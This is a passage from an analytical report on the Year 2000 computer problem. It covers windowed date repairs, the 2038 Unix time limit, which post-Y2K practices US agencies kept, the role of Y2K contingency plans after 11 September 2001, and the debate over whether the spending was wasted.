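The patch was sensible only if somebody came back to it. The Agriculture Department prepared for that by keeping a database of which systems had a windowed repair and when each window ended. But the department's Year 2000 Program Office ran the database, and a House staff member warned that Congress would be wary of requests for Y2K money long after the date. In the banks, according to Computer Weekly's source, many of the people who did the work retired, the documentation was imperfect, and the old programs kept working, so there was never a strong reason to touch them. A manager in 2005 with a window due to expire in 2020 had as little reason to act as a manager in 1988 had to prepare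 for 2000.

### Companies that replaced their systems

Other companies used the deadline to replace old software. Many large companies replaced the separate programs in each department with one enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which runs the main business functions from a shared database. The oil company Mobil gave Y2K as its main reason for doing so. Anderson, Banker and Ravindran (2006), in *Value implications of investments in information technology*, argued that replacing old software had prepared companies to do business online, and that critics were wrong to say they had overspent.

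The three researchers had published a first estimate in 2003. Companies did not normally report their computing costs, so the estimate was possible only because the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, had made listed companies disclose their Y2K costs from the fall of 1998. For 476 of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, the researchers fitted an equation in which market value on 31 March 1999 depended on book value (the net capital invested in the company), earnings and Y2K spending. Among companies with the same book value and earnings, each extra dollar of Y2K spending was associated with about $62 of extra market value. A year later the figure was about $27, and it stayed at that level or higher in 2001 and 2002.

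The 2006 study also found that the value of Fortune 1000 companies rose, on average, with their Y2K spending. The gains were mainly in industries where computing was changing how companies did business, and in those industries the companies that spent more also had higher earnings afterwards. The data did not support the study's prediction that the benefit would shrink when a company's rivals also spent heavily.

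A dollar spent on date repairs cannot plausibly create $62 of value, which is a reason to think the figure also reflects something else, as the researchers suspected. When they added research spending to the equation, the 1999 figure fell to about $45, still several times the value associated with a dollar of research spending. They thought the rest might reflect spending on retraining and reorganization, which accountants do not record as an asset, but by their own estimate this explained only part of it.

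The companies that spent most were also different to begin with. *Y2K spending by entrepreneurial firms* (Anderson, Banker and colleagues, 2001) found higher spending in companies with entrepreneurial characteristics and in more competitive industries. Such companies might have done well without Y2K. The 2003 estimate allowed for the possibility that high value led to high spending, but an equation based on company accounts can easily attribute the effects of good management to computers, because good management does not appear in the accounts.

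Share prices are also hard to interpret, because investors in 1999 were paying a great deal for anything connected with technology. The researchers answered that the link survived the market's fall between 2000 and 2002. This suggests that the bubble wasn't the whole explanation, but a lasting difference in management could also explain why the link survived. The later earnings are better evidence because they do not depend on investors' moods. However, the disclosures combined the cost of correcting old systems with the cost of new ones, so the studies cannot compare companies that replaced their software with those that windowed it. Their closest evidence is that companies with higher Y2K spending were more likely to appear on a list of the best customers of SAP, the German ERP maker.

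The findings do not fit well with Quiggin's view that most of the money was wasted, but they cover only large listed companies, and Brown and Campbell thought that some firms were buying early what they would have bought anyway. The deadline probably made senior executives listen to proposals about computers, which they did not usually do.

### The dates still ahead

Unix-type systems count time in seconds from the start of 1970. Many older ones store the count as a signed 32-bit number, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. The count will reach that limit at 3:14 a.m. universal time on 19 January 2038. One second later it will turn negative, and these systems will read it as a date in December 1901. As with Y2K, the date, the fault and the remedy are all known. The remedy is a 64-bit counter, which will not run out for billions of years.

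By January 2020, according to The Register, developers had patched modern operating systems and applications, and Linux used 64-bit time on 64-bit computers, though work continued on compatibility with older software. Its main concern was embedded hardware, such as medical devices that stay in service for decades. Slashdot readers added that a 64-bit computer can still go wrong if it exchanges data or stores files in an old format. Two older Linux file systems keep 32-bit dates, while the newer ext4 adds two bits, which extends the range by about 400 years.

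Developers had done that much work by 2020, eighteen years before the deadline, without hearings or emergency money. That compares well with 1982, when almost nobody was working on Y2K. But the software they repaired early was still being maintained. Devices that no one updates are in the same position as the bank programs of 2005, and about eleven years remain before 2038. Other date limits fall before and after 2038, unless the owners have since changed them.

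| Date | What runs out | Known from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | Unisys products with a window of 1928–2027; systems shifted by 28 years | Ericson; ESJ |
| 1 January 2030 | Windows with a cut-off of 30; two-digit years in Splunk's repair of 2019 | Ericson; Splunk |
| 19 January 2038 | 32-bit Unix time counters | The Register |
| 1 January 2050 | Various Oracle products, with a window of 1950–2049 | Ericson |
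| 1 January 2070 | The Linux kernel's window of 1999 | LWN |
| 1 January 2080 | Microsoft Exchange, with a window of 1980–2079 | Ericson |

An organization can tell which of these dates apply to it only if someone has kept its inventory of systems up to date and written down the cut-offs.

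## What organizations kept after 2000 and what they shut down

Federal agencies had usually created that inventory during their Y2K work. That work also gave them test plans, contingency plans, experience with outside reviewers, and senior managers who knew how much depended on their computers. GAO tried to record these gains while people still remembered them. Between March and mid-August 2000, its staff contacted the 24 major departments and agencies, read the final reports of the President's Council and the Senate committee, and held a meeting of 22 people from Congress, the agencies and business.

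Nine of the 24 agencies sent formal accounts of what they had learned. GAO did not check these accounts, so its September 2000 review is a good guide to what agencies thought they had gained but not to what they actually gained. GAO's *Information Security* (2000), published six days before that review, summarized more than 50 audit reports on the same agencies' computers, issued between July 1999 and August 2000. The auditors were looking for security weaknesses, but they also checked several things that Y2K work should have improved, such as plans for keeping systems running.

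### Inventories and records of changes

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told GAO that it could now see what equipment, software and licenses each of its offices had, which it could not do before. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had recorded its systems and their links to each other and to outside partners, and had already used those records in several department-wide projects. That is better evidence than most agencies offered, since they mainly described what they expected to do.

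The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which spent about $1 billion on Y2K, had more trouble. *Lessons the Internal Revenue Service Can Apply From Its Year 2000 Efforts* (2000), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, draws on nearly two years of audits, so it relies less on the agency's own account. At one point the IRS's central inventory listed more than 200,000 desktop and laptop computers, though the agency had only about 100,000 employees. A contractor counted the telecommunications equipment at 415 sites, but the IRS eventually decided the count was too inaccurate to use. In July 1999 the IRS reported that more than 97 percent of its telecommunications equipment was compliant, but auditors who checked 21 sites could not determine the status of 19 percent of the equipment there. A month earlier the agency had discovered that it needed almost 20,000 new workstations, for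 which it had no budget.

The IRS responded by setting up an office to modernize how it managed its equipment. The inspector general urged the agency to maintain its Y2K inventory as the basis for that work. After spending $1 billion, the IRS had a flawed inventory and an office that might improve it.

Any such list goes out of date unless staff record each change to the systems on it. This is easy to get wrong, and the FAA had logged hundreds of changes that its Y2K office never heard about. The State Department, the Defense Department and EPA all told GAO that they had adopted new or stronger procedures for approving and recording changes because of Y2K. But when GAO surveyed 16 agencies in May 2000, it found their policies for controlling software changes inadequate, and many had no formal written procedures. The security audits found significant weaknesses in these controls at 19 of the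 21 agencies where auditors checked them.

Of everything agencies built for Y2K, the system inventory most clearly became a permanent legal duty. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 requires the head of each agency to keep an inventory of its major information systems, including their connections to other systems, and to update it at least once a year. But Congress passed the law because of concerns about computer security, and an agency could comply by updating its Y2K list or by starting again, so the law does not prove that the old lists survived.

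### Testing and outside review

Before Y2K, the IRS had tested individual tax processing systems but had never followed a transaction through every system that would handle it. It expected to process about 213 million returns in 2000, so it built an end-to-end test and completed it in December 1999. Staff started without listing all the paths a transaction might take, and a contractor had to reconcile their notes with the test database before anyone could judge how complete the test had been. Several times the testers received the wrong version of a program and had to rerun everything.

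Even so, the IRS gained a database of transaction paths, and the staff put the whole method, including plans and templates, on a website for later use. The inspector general suggested testing this way every year but warned that future tests would have less time and could not include as much checking. The method had relied on an emergency budget, so it would be hard to repeat on an ordinary one.

The Defense Department developed a technique it called "thin line" analysis. Staff traced the path information had to follow for a particular mission to succeed, identified every system on that path, and tested those systems together. The department said it would include computer security and infrastructure protection in its routine exercises.

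Organizations that tested well for Y2K did not necessarily manage other computer risks well. In October 1999 GAO reported that the Financial Management Service, the Treasury bureau that makes and collects most federal payments, had established all 11 of the organizational processes in GAO's guide to Y2K testing. That month GAO also reported that the bureau's weak computer security, which had no comparable deadline for repair, put billions of dollars of payments at significant risk of loss or fraud.

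Outside review lasted better, partly because it did not depend on Y2K. The Defense Department auditors who issued more than 200 reports on the department's Y2K progress worked in permanent offices that existed before and after the problem. The Customs Service planned to keep two parts of its independent review program, an automated tool for finding anomalies in data and agency-wide teams that examined procedures. The Energy Department, which had hired outsiders to check its program code, recommended using them to find all kinds of errors, not only date errors. By 2000, security auditors had examined the controls on operating systems and similar software at 18 of the 24 agencies, up from nine in 1998. GAO attributed some of this increase to interest from Congress, and Y2K may have had little to do with it.

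### Contingency plans and managers' attention

Contingency plans proved useful during the rollover. At the Energy Department's Oak Ridge site, staff testing the system that tracks nuclear material found that one program had begun naming its files with four-digit years while the program receiving them expected two-digit years. They moved the data on magnetic tape, following a plan they had updated and rehearsed for Y2K, and soon corrected the fault. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told GAO that its Y2K planning had strengthened its general plan for continuing operations and left it better prepared for several emergencies at once. The State Department said its plans would apply to failures of the systems they covered, whatever the cause.

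The security audits give a much worse picture. They covered six areas, which GAO had also summarized in September 1998.

| Area | Agencies with significant weaknesses, 1998 | Agencies with significant weaknesses, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and managing security | 17 of 17 checked | 21 of 21 checked |
| Control of access to data and systems | 23 of 23 | 24 of 24 |
| Control of software changes | 14 of 18 | 19 of 21 |
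| Dividing duties so that no one person controls a process | 16 of 17 | 17 of 20 |
| Control of operating systems and similar software | 9 of 9 | 18 of 18 |
| Keeping services running after a disruption | 20 of 20 | 20 of 21 |

GAO warned against reading the higher numbers as a decline, since the auditors had looked in more places. The last row is harder to explain this way, because it barely changed during the two years when agencies were writing and rehearsing contingency plans. Agencies commonly had not worked out which operations to restore first and had not fully tested their recovery plans, though Y2K should have made them do both.

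Part of the explanation is that the two sets of plans dealt with different events. Y2K plans were for a system that might fail on a known night, with extra staff on duty and the building intact. The auditors checked whether agencies could recover their systems and data after a power failure, fire or natural disaster that came without warning. Some of the audits also took place before the Y2K plans were finished. But in February 2000, just after the rollover, GAO reported that the IRS had not sufficiently planned or tested how to restore its critical systems after an unexpected event. That month, the Treasury's inspector general also found significant deficiencies in the Customs Service's ability to restore its critical systems. Customs was one of the agencies that had promised to apply its Y2K discipline to other projects.

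Managers' attention is the hardest of these gains to measure. In August 1998 the Secretary of Defense ordered the department's leaders to treat Y2K as a major threat to military readiness, and the department called that order the turning point. A year later it announced a "Y2K like" process for tracking whether its financial systems complied with the law. The Department of Housing and Urban Development extended its Y2K project tracking to all its new systems. At the IRS, the Commissioner's committee of senior executives had brought quick attention to problems, and the inspector general wanted similar oversight for other large projects.

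EPA told GAO that Y2K had taught it to keep senior managers involved in computing all the time. In July 2000, GAO described the agency's security planning as "largely a paper exercise". EPA's inspector general had reported many of the most serious security weaknesses to managers in 1997. Over the next three years, with a deadline approaching and outsiders grading their progress, the managers got their systems through Y2K but left known weaknesses in those systems unfixed.

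### The test of 11 September 2001

Twenty months after the rollover, terrorists destroyed the World Trade Center, a few hundred feet from some of the most important offices in American finance. The attack tested contingency plans that firms had recently written and rehearsed for Y2K. Computerworld put Wall Street's Y2K spending at $5 billion.

Nine days after the September 11 attacks, Harvey Pitt, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the Senate that much of the securities industry's success in responding was due to its Y2K preparation (Pitt, 2001, *The Condition of the U.S. Financial Markets Following the Recent Terrorist Attacks*). He said that virtually all the firms with serious physical damage had moved promptly to recovery sites. Nasdaq's offices near the towers lost power and normal communications, and it moved about 200 employees to Connecticut and New Jersey.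 Gregor Bailar, the chief information officer of Nasdaq's parent company, reached senior managers through a crisis telephone line. He told Computerworld that he was glad Y2K had given the company a chance to rehearse a disaster. The Irish Times' *Top NY firms in crisis mode* reported that firms were putting their Y2K plans into operation, including bunkers built for the rollover.

*Challenges to the Payments System Following September 11* (Stewart, 2002) gives the most specific account of how Y2K preparation helped after the attacks. Jamie Stewart, then chief operating officer of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said that before Y2K, senior managers and boards had told their staff to work out how to run whole businesses during a disruption, not only the back offices. Firms decided which processes were essential and what minimum output each had to maintain. They also kept lists of telephone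 numbers for banks, regulators and suppliers of power and communications, and improved how decisions passed between managers and business units.

Roger Ferguson, then the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, also said in *September 11, the Federal Reserve, and the Financial System* (2003) that Y2K preparations had helped the financial system withstand the attacks. In Fortune (2016), he recalled that some of the tools and plans the central bank used that week were first conceived for Y2K.

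Organizations outside Wall Street benefited too. An official who had worked on Florida's state computers recalled in Government Technology that his staff had consulted their Y2K plans, which were still current, before the Nimda computer virus struck a week after the September 11 attacks. Few of the state's systems were harmed. He credited contingency planning in general, including the Y2K plans.

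### What the plans had missed

Y2K planners had prepared for computer failures, but the September 11 attacks cost firms people, buildings and telephone lines. GAO's *Potential Terrorist Attacks* (2003) gives the best independent evidence of how the plans performed, because GAO examined the arrangements themselves. Some firms had no backup site. Others had one so close to their main office that the police closed off both, and some backup sites were too small or lacked the necessary equipment or software. Some firms could not find their employees, or the employees could not reach the backup site. Several firms that thought they had separate backup telephone lines found that they did not, because many lines ran through one Verizon building, which was wrecked when a nearby tower collapsed.

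Stewart traced many of these failures to planners' assumption that only one firm would be out of action at any time. They had therefore tested the link from a firm's backup site to other firms' main offices. On 11 September many firms moved at once, and backup sites had to connect to one another for the first time. The SEC drew a similar lesson from a meeting of regulators. Planners had understood during Y2K that financial firms depended on each other, but had generally not allowed for an event that disabled a whole region, and some firms lost their main and backup sites at the same time.

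The Bank of New York, for example, was one of two banks that handled payment for most US government bond trades. It had to evacuate four buildings and more than 8,300 staff, and it lost the connection to its accounts at the Federal Reserve. By 12 September it had received more than $31 billion for the clearing corporation that settles those trades but could not pass the money on. Trades that failed to settle rose from about $500 million on a normal day to more than $450 billion.

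The central bank kept the financial system going by providing banks with more than $323 billion between 11 and 14 September. Its direct loans to banks on 12 September came to about $46 billion, more than two hundred times the daily average of the month before. Many other solutions were improvised. One brokerage took over a hotel and turned the rooms into offices, Verizon ran cables along the street, and exchanges gave rivals space on their trading floors. The stock exchanges reopened on 17 September, after a weekend of testing connections. Most of the main exchanges and clearing organizations had escaped damage, and GAO noted that reopening would have taken longer if any of them had been hit directly.

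It is therefore uncertain how much of the recovery was due to Y2K work. Nearly all the evidence is testimony from managers and regulators who had run or overseen that work, given when many people thought the money had been wasted. McConnell, an SEC official, was more cautious than his chairman, telling Government Executive (*Disaster and Recovery*, 2001) that the recovery might be "part of the payoff". Many firms would have had backup sites anyway. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks, never stopped, and staff were running it from a backup site that morning, as they regularly did. Nobody compared firms that had planned well for Y2K with firms that had planned badly, which could have settled the question.

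Still, the witnesses worked for different organizations and all described written plans, rehearsals, contact lists, and managers who had already discussed what to do. Stewart also listed the failures, which makes his praise more credible. John McCarthy, former deputy director of the federal Y2K information center, told Computerworld that Y2K had moved such planning from the technical staff to the boardroom. But he acknowledged that if he had asked a company before the attacks to pay for a plan covering two planes crashing into its building, "they would have told me no thanks".

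The test also came soon after the preparations, which Stewart twice called fortunate. A contact list from 1999 would have been much less useful in 2006. Government Executive reported that by late 2001 only a quarter of small agencies and companies had a plan for continuing business in an emergency, compared with half of medium-sized ones and 85 percent of large ones. It noted that planning was meant to continue after Y2K.

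GAO's follow-up in 2002 found that the market organizations had improved since the attacks but still had significant gaps. It examined 15 exchanges, clearing organizations and similar bodies. Four had no backup facility, and six had one only two to ten miles from the main site. Nine had no procedure to ensure that capable staff would be available if an attack disabled the people at the main site. Regulators had generally not reviewed what brokerages were doing. According to GAO, standing rules on business continuity for markets and brokers followed in 2003 and 2004. The Y2K plans lasted long enough to help, but planning became a permanent requirement only after the attacks.

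### The bodies that closed

By then the organizations that had run the national Y2K effort were gone. The Senate committee had disbanded in February 2000, as its charter required, and the President's Council issued its final report that spring. The United Nations had set up the International Y2K Cooperation Center to coordinate the national efforts, and the UN's second meeting of national coordinators drew representatives from more than 170 countries. The center also closed in early 2000.

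The government's Information Coordination Center had an even shorter life. President Clinton created it in June 1999 to collect reports of failures, and the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem noted that it had started late and had problems in a practice run that December. Some 175 to 200 people worked there over the New Year, many of them senior officials who could have made decisions on the spot. Its staff did the same at the end of February, in case computers mishandled the leap day. For the rollover, emergency managers in all fifty states were on duty and in direct contact with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) at the same time, for the first time in anticipation of a single hazard. FEMA and the states were considering whether to adopt the center's reporting system when the Senate committee disbanded.

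Closing committees that dealt only with Y2K was sensible. The President's Council was a greater loss, because it had a full-time chairman with the president's support, industry working groups, and regular reports on the state of each industry. Parts of this arrangement survived elsewhere. The Chief Information Officers Council, a committee of agencies' senior computing officials that predated the President's Council, continued and informally agreed to keep cooperating with its counterpart for the states. Richard Clarke, who coordinated infrastructure protection at the White House, said that his program was using the same kind of partnership with business. Companies were setting up centers to share information about attacks and weaknesses, and by mid-June 2000 the financial and telecommunications industries each had one. Y2K was only part of the reason for these centers, since the directive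 of May 1998 also encouraged them.

The special money and staffing rules ended as well. Congress had approved the emergency fund only for Y2K. In January 2000 the State Department's chief information officer testified that a lack of current funding was one of the main things stopping agencies from starting work on infrastructure protection. To keep programmers, the government had let agencies rehire retirees without the usual cut in their pay or pension and offer retention allowances of up to 25 percent. GAO thought such measures might be needed again, because federal pay for computing staff remained below what companies offered. Some experienced people had moved to private firms. Kathleen Adams, who had worked on the Social Security Administration's repairs, attended GAO's meeting in 2000 as a vice president of a contractor. McCarthy, of the information center, was at a consulting firm by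 September 2001. Two cases prove little, but they fit the pattern of a one-off effort, after which the government must pay outside firms for skills it once had on staff.

### A problem that would not end

GAO wanted to replace the lost leadership with a permanent chief information officer for the whole government. It had proposed such a post before Y2K and now had an example of what one full-time leader could do. Three bills before Congress in 2000 called for a central leader on computing, though they differed on the form. Senator Robert Bennett, who had chaired the Senate Y2K committee, supported the idea at GAO's meeting. Others there disagreed or were unsure.

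OMB opposed a separate office. Its director said that OMB's deputy director for management could do the job with help from OMB's regulatory office, and that a new one would have to duplicate OMB's staff. GAO answered that those officials had no time. The regulatory office alone handled 3,000 to 5,000 requests a year from agencies wanting to collect information from the public, and reviewed about 500 regulations. OMB's director had himself described that office as very heavily worked.

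The underlying disagreement between OMB and GAO was over whether methods that had worked on a finite problem would also work for security. OMB pointed out that the President's Council had dealt with one issue for a limited time, and said its approach "may or may not be" the best for other problems. GAO replied that protecting critical infrastructure involved so many organizations that someone had to coordinate them, as the chairman of the President's Council had done.

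Y2K had in some ways made the security problem worse. To get its repairs checked in time, the FAA had let 36 Chinese nationals review the code of eight mission-critical systems without the background checks its own policy called for. Agencies had put off other computing projects and now wanted to start them all. The Senate committee found that money for infrastructure protection was spread over 15 agencies, which answered to nine congressional committees.

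Later events support OMB's view of how different the two problems were. Stephen Horn applied his Y2K method to security and issued the first security report card in September 2000. The overall grade was a D-minus, and in 2001 and 2002 it was an F. The law came to require annual reviews, and Congress held hearings, yet GAO reported in July 2005 that weaknesses persisted across the 24 major agencies. Grades, hearings and audits worked much less well for security than for Y2K, because security had no date after which a late agency would visibly fail, no standard repair, and no test that could show a system to be secure.

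The government never fully tried what GAO had recommended, so the same record does not refute GAO. The government kept the audits and grades but left out the full-time leader with the president's support. The E-Government Act of 2002 created an office for electronic government inside OMB, and in 2009 President Obama gave its head the title of federal chief information officer. This arrangement was close to what OMB had wanted in 2000, and it came nine years after the President's Council closed.

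OMB's objection was also an argument for the permanent office it opposed. If security differed from Y2K because the threat would keep changing and never end, there was reason to doubt that a temporary council could deal with it and reason to want an office that would last.

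## Was the money wasted? Comparing those who prepared with those who did not

Governments and companies spent the money to prevent failures, and the inventories, plans and repairs that outlasted the deadline were by-products. Quiggin argued that the work had prevented few failures that mattered. He accepted that it stopped some minor problems and brought side benefits, but he thought most of the spending on Y2K itself had achieved nothing. The people who ran the repairs generally disagreed. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the repairs, so both sides have had to compare those who prepared with those who did not.

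### Quiggin's case

Quiggin's best evidence is that little went wrong in places that had barely prepared. In the first hour of 2000, the worst computer failure anyone reported from Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. As midnight approached New York, Europe had already entered the new year without serious trouble, including Italy, which had repaired only its critical systems, and the Eastern European countries that had done almost nothing. Small businesses and schools that had not prepared reopened in January with few problems. Quiggin thought that if the usual account of Y2K were right, the worst damage should have come in the less advanced countries that still ran old mainframes.

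He also pointed to 1999, when many organizations began their 2000 fiscal year and their accounting systems had to handle the new dates months early. Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of all failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. But nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so the same ratio implied none in 2000. Quiggin had argued in the Australian Financial Review in September 1999 that the bug might never bite, so this was not hindsight.

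He concluded that most organizations should have waited for systems to fail before fixing them, and repaired in advance only the few that had to run without interruption, such as an aircraft's navigation system. Computers had always broken down, and organizations had learned to work around the failures.

Quiggin's last complaint was that nobody checked afterwards whether the money had been well spent. The official estimate of Australia's spending was A$12 billion. The government accounted for it in a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits. In the United States, the final report of the President's Council ran to about 30 pages, mostly on the council's own activities. Quiggin thought the A$12 billion estimate might be too high, given how little of it the federal government had spent.

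### A price for the waste

The market researcher IDC estimated that exaggerating the danger had caused $70 billion of overspending worldwide, according to Barton in *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers*. IDC based this on a survey of 10,000 organizations in 17 countries, its own statistics on computer use in 52 countries, and its analysts' views of what had happened in more than 40. Barton does not explain how IDC combined these or decided which spending was excessive.

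Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission, called IDC's logic flawed. He said IDC had looked at the effects of Y2K in countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended much less on technology than New Zealand or Britain did. IDC had also told clients for two years that Y2K would not be a catastrophe, so it had a position to defend. It counted contingency planning as part of the waste, although Wall Street firms used those plans in September 2001.

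Even if IDC's estimate of overspending is accurate, it does not support Quiggin's conclusion. The same project put worldwide spending at $320 billion, so by IDC's figures about 22 percent was overspending and most of the money was not wasted.

### How unprepared were the unprepared?

Logan gave the most common reply, that countries that did little had little to repair. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) tested this in its final report by adjusting each country's spending for its dependence on computers. Nobody had counted digital systems by country, so the center used telephone lines as a substitute and divided IDC's spending estimates for 1999 by the number of lines. Thomas reproduces three of the results.

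| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 | Telephone lines in 1997 | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

Italy therefore spent half as much per line as the United States, well above "little or nothing". But comparing only 1999 overstates Italy's relative spending. IDC put total American spending at $134 billion, only about a quarter of it in 1999, whereas Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999 and the country probably spent most of its money that year. Over the whole period the United States may have spent several times as much per line. Across the 50 countries in the index, spending ranged from $318 per line in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The center thought that countries more dependent on computers had naturally spent proportionately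 more, but the per-line figures were already meant to adjust for that, and the gap is still very large.

John Koskinen of the President's Council gave a more specific version of the argument in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), saying that many power and telephone systems in developing countries turned out to use analog gauges, which did not depend on the date. Quiggin accepted that very poor countries had few computers to fail but called the argument absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. Both men can be right, since Koskinen was talking about utility controls and Quiggin mainly about office computers.

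For Italy, a better reply is that its large organizations had prepared. Robin Guenier, who ran the British campaign body Taskforce 2000, wrote in 2000 that the Italian and Spanish governments had been less active in public than the American or British ones, but that big companies there had treated Y2K as a global problem. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem likewise thought forecasters had underestimated how much multinational companies did for the countries they worked in. Motorola, for example, paid overtime for support that kept paging and radio networks in Italy running over the New Year, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bugs' bite wasn't worse*. Its $225 million Y2K budget also paid for help to its Asian suppliers. Quiggin himself says that Italy repaired its critical systems, which is close to what he advised, so its experience cannot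 show what would have happened to a rich country that did nothing.

### What the latecomers borrowed

Countries that started late also used work that others had paid for. Koskinen's favorite example was elevators. Engineers at first feared that date-sensitive chips might stop elevators, but about a year of testing showed that they did not have the problem, so anyone who started in 1999 could skip testing them. In mid-1999, American chemical manufacturers and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure that listed the few systems at risk in a chemical plant and explained how to fix them. By then, code was also much cheaper to repair. The Conversation made a similar argument about software patches, which makers issued worldwide, so that customers who had never thought about Y2K received repaired programs.

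Quiggin disagreed. He wrote that if the job really required checking vast numbers of individual devices, other people's checks should not have helped much, and that if copying worked so well, Australia should have copied Italy.

His first objection fails for devices of the same model, since testing one elevator controller shows whether the same model will work in other buildings. It is stronger for software that organizations wrote for themselves, which nobody else could test. His second objection is a fair criticism of Australia, or of any one country deciding alone. But somebody had to test the elevators and pay for the early tools, or there would have been nothing to copy. Large organizations could not have waited anyway. Koskinen said that the US government began coordinated work in 1995 and was still repairing systems in mid-1999, and that the big banks would say the same.

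The late starters also relied on people. Participants at a conference described in *Why The Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2017) were surprised by how little had gone wrong, and attributed this partly to staff who had switched to manual operation. The Senate committee noted that many countries began so late that contingency plans were their only option, and that the plans worked better than expected.

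### Failures that hardly anyone noticed

January 2000 seemed quiet partly because countries and companies did not report all their problems. Thirty-two countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, reported no incidents on the Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had covered many incidents in those countries. Koskinen told reporters that some American companies were probably having small problems and keeping them to themselves. Surveys before the rollover had found that more than 70 percent of companies had already had Y2K faults, almost all of them unknown to the public.

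That last figure undermines Quiggin's claim that 1999 had been free of trouble but supports his claim that the trouble was cheap to fix. He quoted it to support fixing on failure. Several poorly prepared groups left a record of what happened to them.

| Group | State of preparation | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small merchants using one card-payment program | More than 7,000 had not installed an upgrade the maker had told them about in February 1999 | More than 470,000 duplicate charges to customers | GAO |
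| Health care providers billing Medicare | Most had not upgraded their systems | 872 submitters sent the 50,475 misdated claims, and contractors returned them | GAO |
| Welfare offices in Guam | Replacement systems were not ready | Staff processed six programs by hand | GAO |
| A power station in Kazakhstan | No money for replacements | Staff ran the plant by hand, with 250 devices to control on each generating unit | GAO |
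| Small businesses in France | Not known | More than 15 percent had malfunctions | Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem |
| Private firms in Britain | National campaign since 1996 | About 5 percent had failures | Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem |

The French and British figures are weak evidence that the British campaign paid off, because they cover different kinds of firm and the committee did not verify the incidents it listed.

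The card merchants come closest to a fair test. They all used the same program, and its maker had written a repair a year earlier. Systems without the repair failed, so the fault was real. By 19 January more than 5,800 merchants had fixed their systems, and a week later two large card companies said that they had corrected the vast majority of the duplicate charges. Fixing on failure worked for shops because the repair already existed, which is not quite the situation Quiggin had in mind.

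The Medicare errors were predictable. According to *Y2K tests show Medicare claims data problems*, the claims processor Nationwide found in tests before 2000 that 2 to 3 percent of the providers using one billing program sent claims dated 1900 or 1901. These providers had used the program correctly, but their computers could not produce a date after 1999.

### Failures that could have been worse

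The most serious American failure happened at the Defense Department, which had prepared heavily. Shortly after midnight Greenwich time, a fault in a ground station left the department unable to process information from one of its satellite intelligence systems. Backup procedures let it meet its most urgent needs, but at less than its normal peacetime level of activity, until it restored the station on 3 January. Thomas attributes the failure to a mistaken Y2K repair. If he is right, the failure counts against the repairs. A Y2K update also caused problems in Milwaukee, where it put so many errors into the telephone company Ameritech's government listings that the company agreed to reprint them.

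The FAA had no backup for the wind-shear alerts that failed at eight airport sites. The outages lasted from five minutes to two hours and twelve minutes, and they did no harm because the weather was not severe.

A British failure did do harm. From January 2000, a computer system used by nine hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, which it used to estimate their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. It wrongly put more than 150 women in the low-risk group, and the hospitals told them that they needed no further tests. The system had worked perfectly for ten years and kept running despite the error, which was discovered only because a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. Thomas describes the case in his lecture and in an article reprinted by Gulf Times, but does not say whether the hospitals had checked the system beforehand.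 This is the hardest case for Quiggin's approach of fixing systems when they fail, because an owner would not know to fix a system that seems to be working.

### Faults found before the date

Thomas's main evidence is a list of faults that engineers found and repaired in time, but its sources vary in quality. Britain's Ministry of Defence admitted that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired, according to a report in The Times in December 1998. The Times also covered Visa's decision to fine banks whose terminals could not read cards expiring in "00", a fault in about 10 percent of terminals. Thomas learned of an error on BP's offshore oil platforms from consultants in his own firm, who had found it and said BP told them that this discovery alone justified its whole Y2K program. His accounts of a Swedish reactor that shut down when its operators set the clocks forward, and of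 ships that would have lost steering, come from a single website.

He gives no reliable total. In his lecture he refers to thousands of errors found and corrected, and in his later article to tens of thousands of failures prevented. His Y2K work for Deloitte also gave him a stake in the answer.

Other organizations reported similar findings. When Chrysler set the clocks at an assembly plant forward to 31 December 1999, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Los Angeles County told Koskinen that about 60 percent of its computer systems would have stopped, including those that paid benefits and wages. An executive at the telephone company Bell Atlantic, which spent close to $400 million, told Nextgov (1999) that its tests had found serious problems. All of these people had spending to justify, but the Chrysler test was so simple that its result is hard to misread.

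The tests also showed where the danger was small. The food company Kraft had to check 832 industrial controllers to find about three with a date problem. About 83 used dates at all, and 4 percent of those had the problem. Even three mattered, because Kraft could not sell food that might be undercooked. It said it would have to shut down a process if its controller failed. The Senate committee reported that forecasters in late 1998 and early 1999 had expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the small processors built into equipment, to fail. By the end of 1999, tests suggested that only 0.001 percent would. The Cooperation Center added that the "failure" of such equipment often meant only that it gave managers wrong information.

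Quiggin was therefore largely right about chips. He had reasoned that no competent engineer would make a device depend on the date, since replacing its battery would reset the clock. He also argued that earlier leap years had passed without trouble, but this was wrong. On 31 December 1996, the controllers at an aluminum plant subtracted the number of the day, 366, from 366 and could not handle the result of zero. The whole system shut down, damaging equipment and stopping production for a long time. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which used the same software, heard about the failure in time to override the software by hand.

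In *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, a post written 25 years after the rollover, Quiggin described sitting on the board of a government body that mainly published reports, where the recommended checks included the microwave ovens. When programmers objected to the post, he agreed that the repair work had succeeded in big organizations with critical systems that relied on correct dates. He still objected to treating everyone else the same way. This claim is much narrower than the one in his 2005 article, and most of the evidence supports it.

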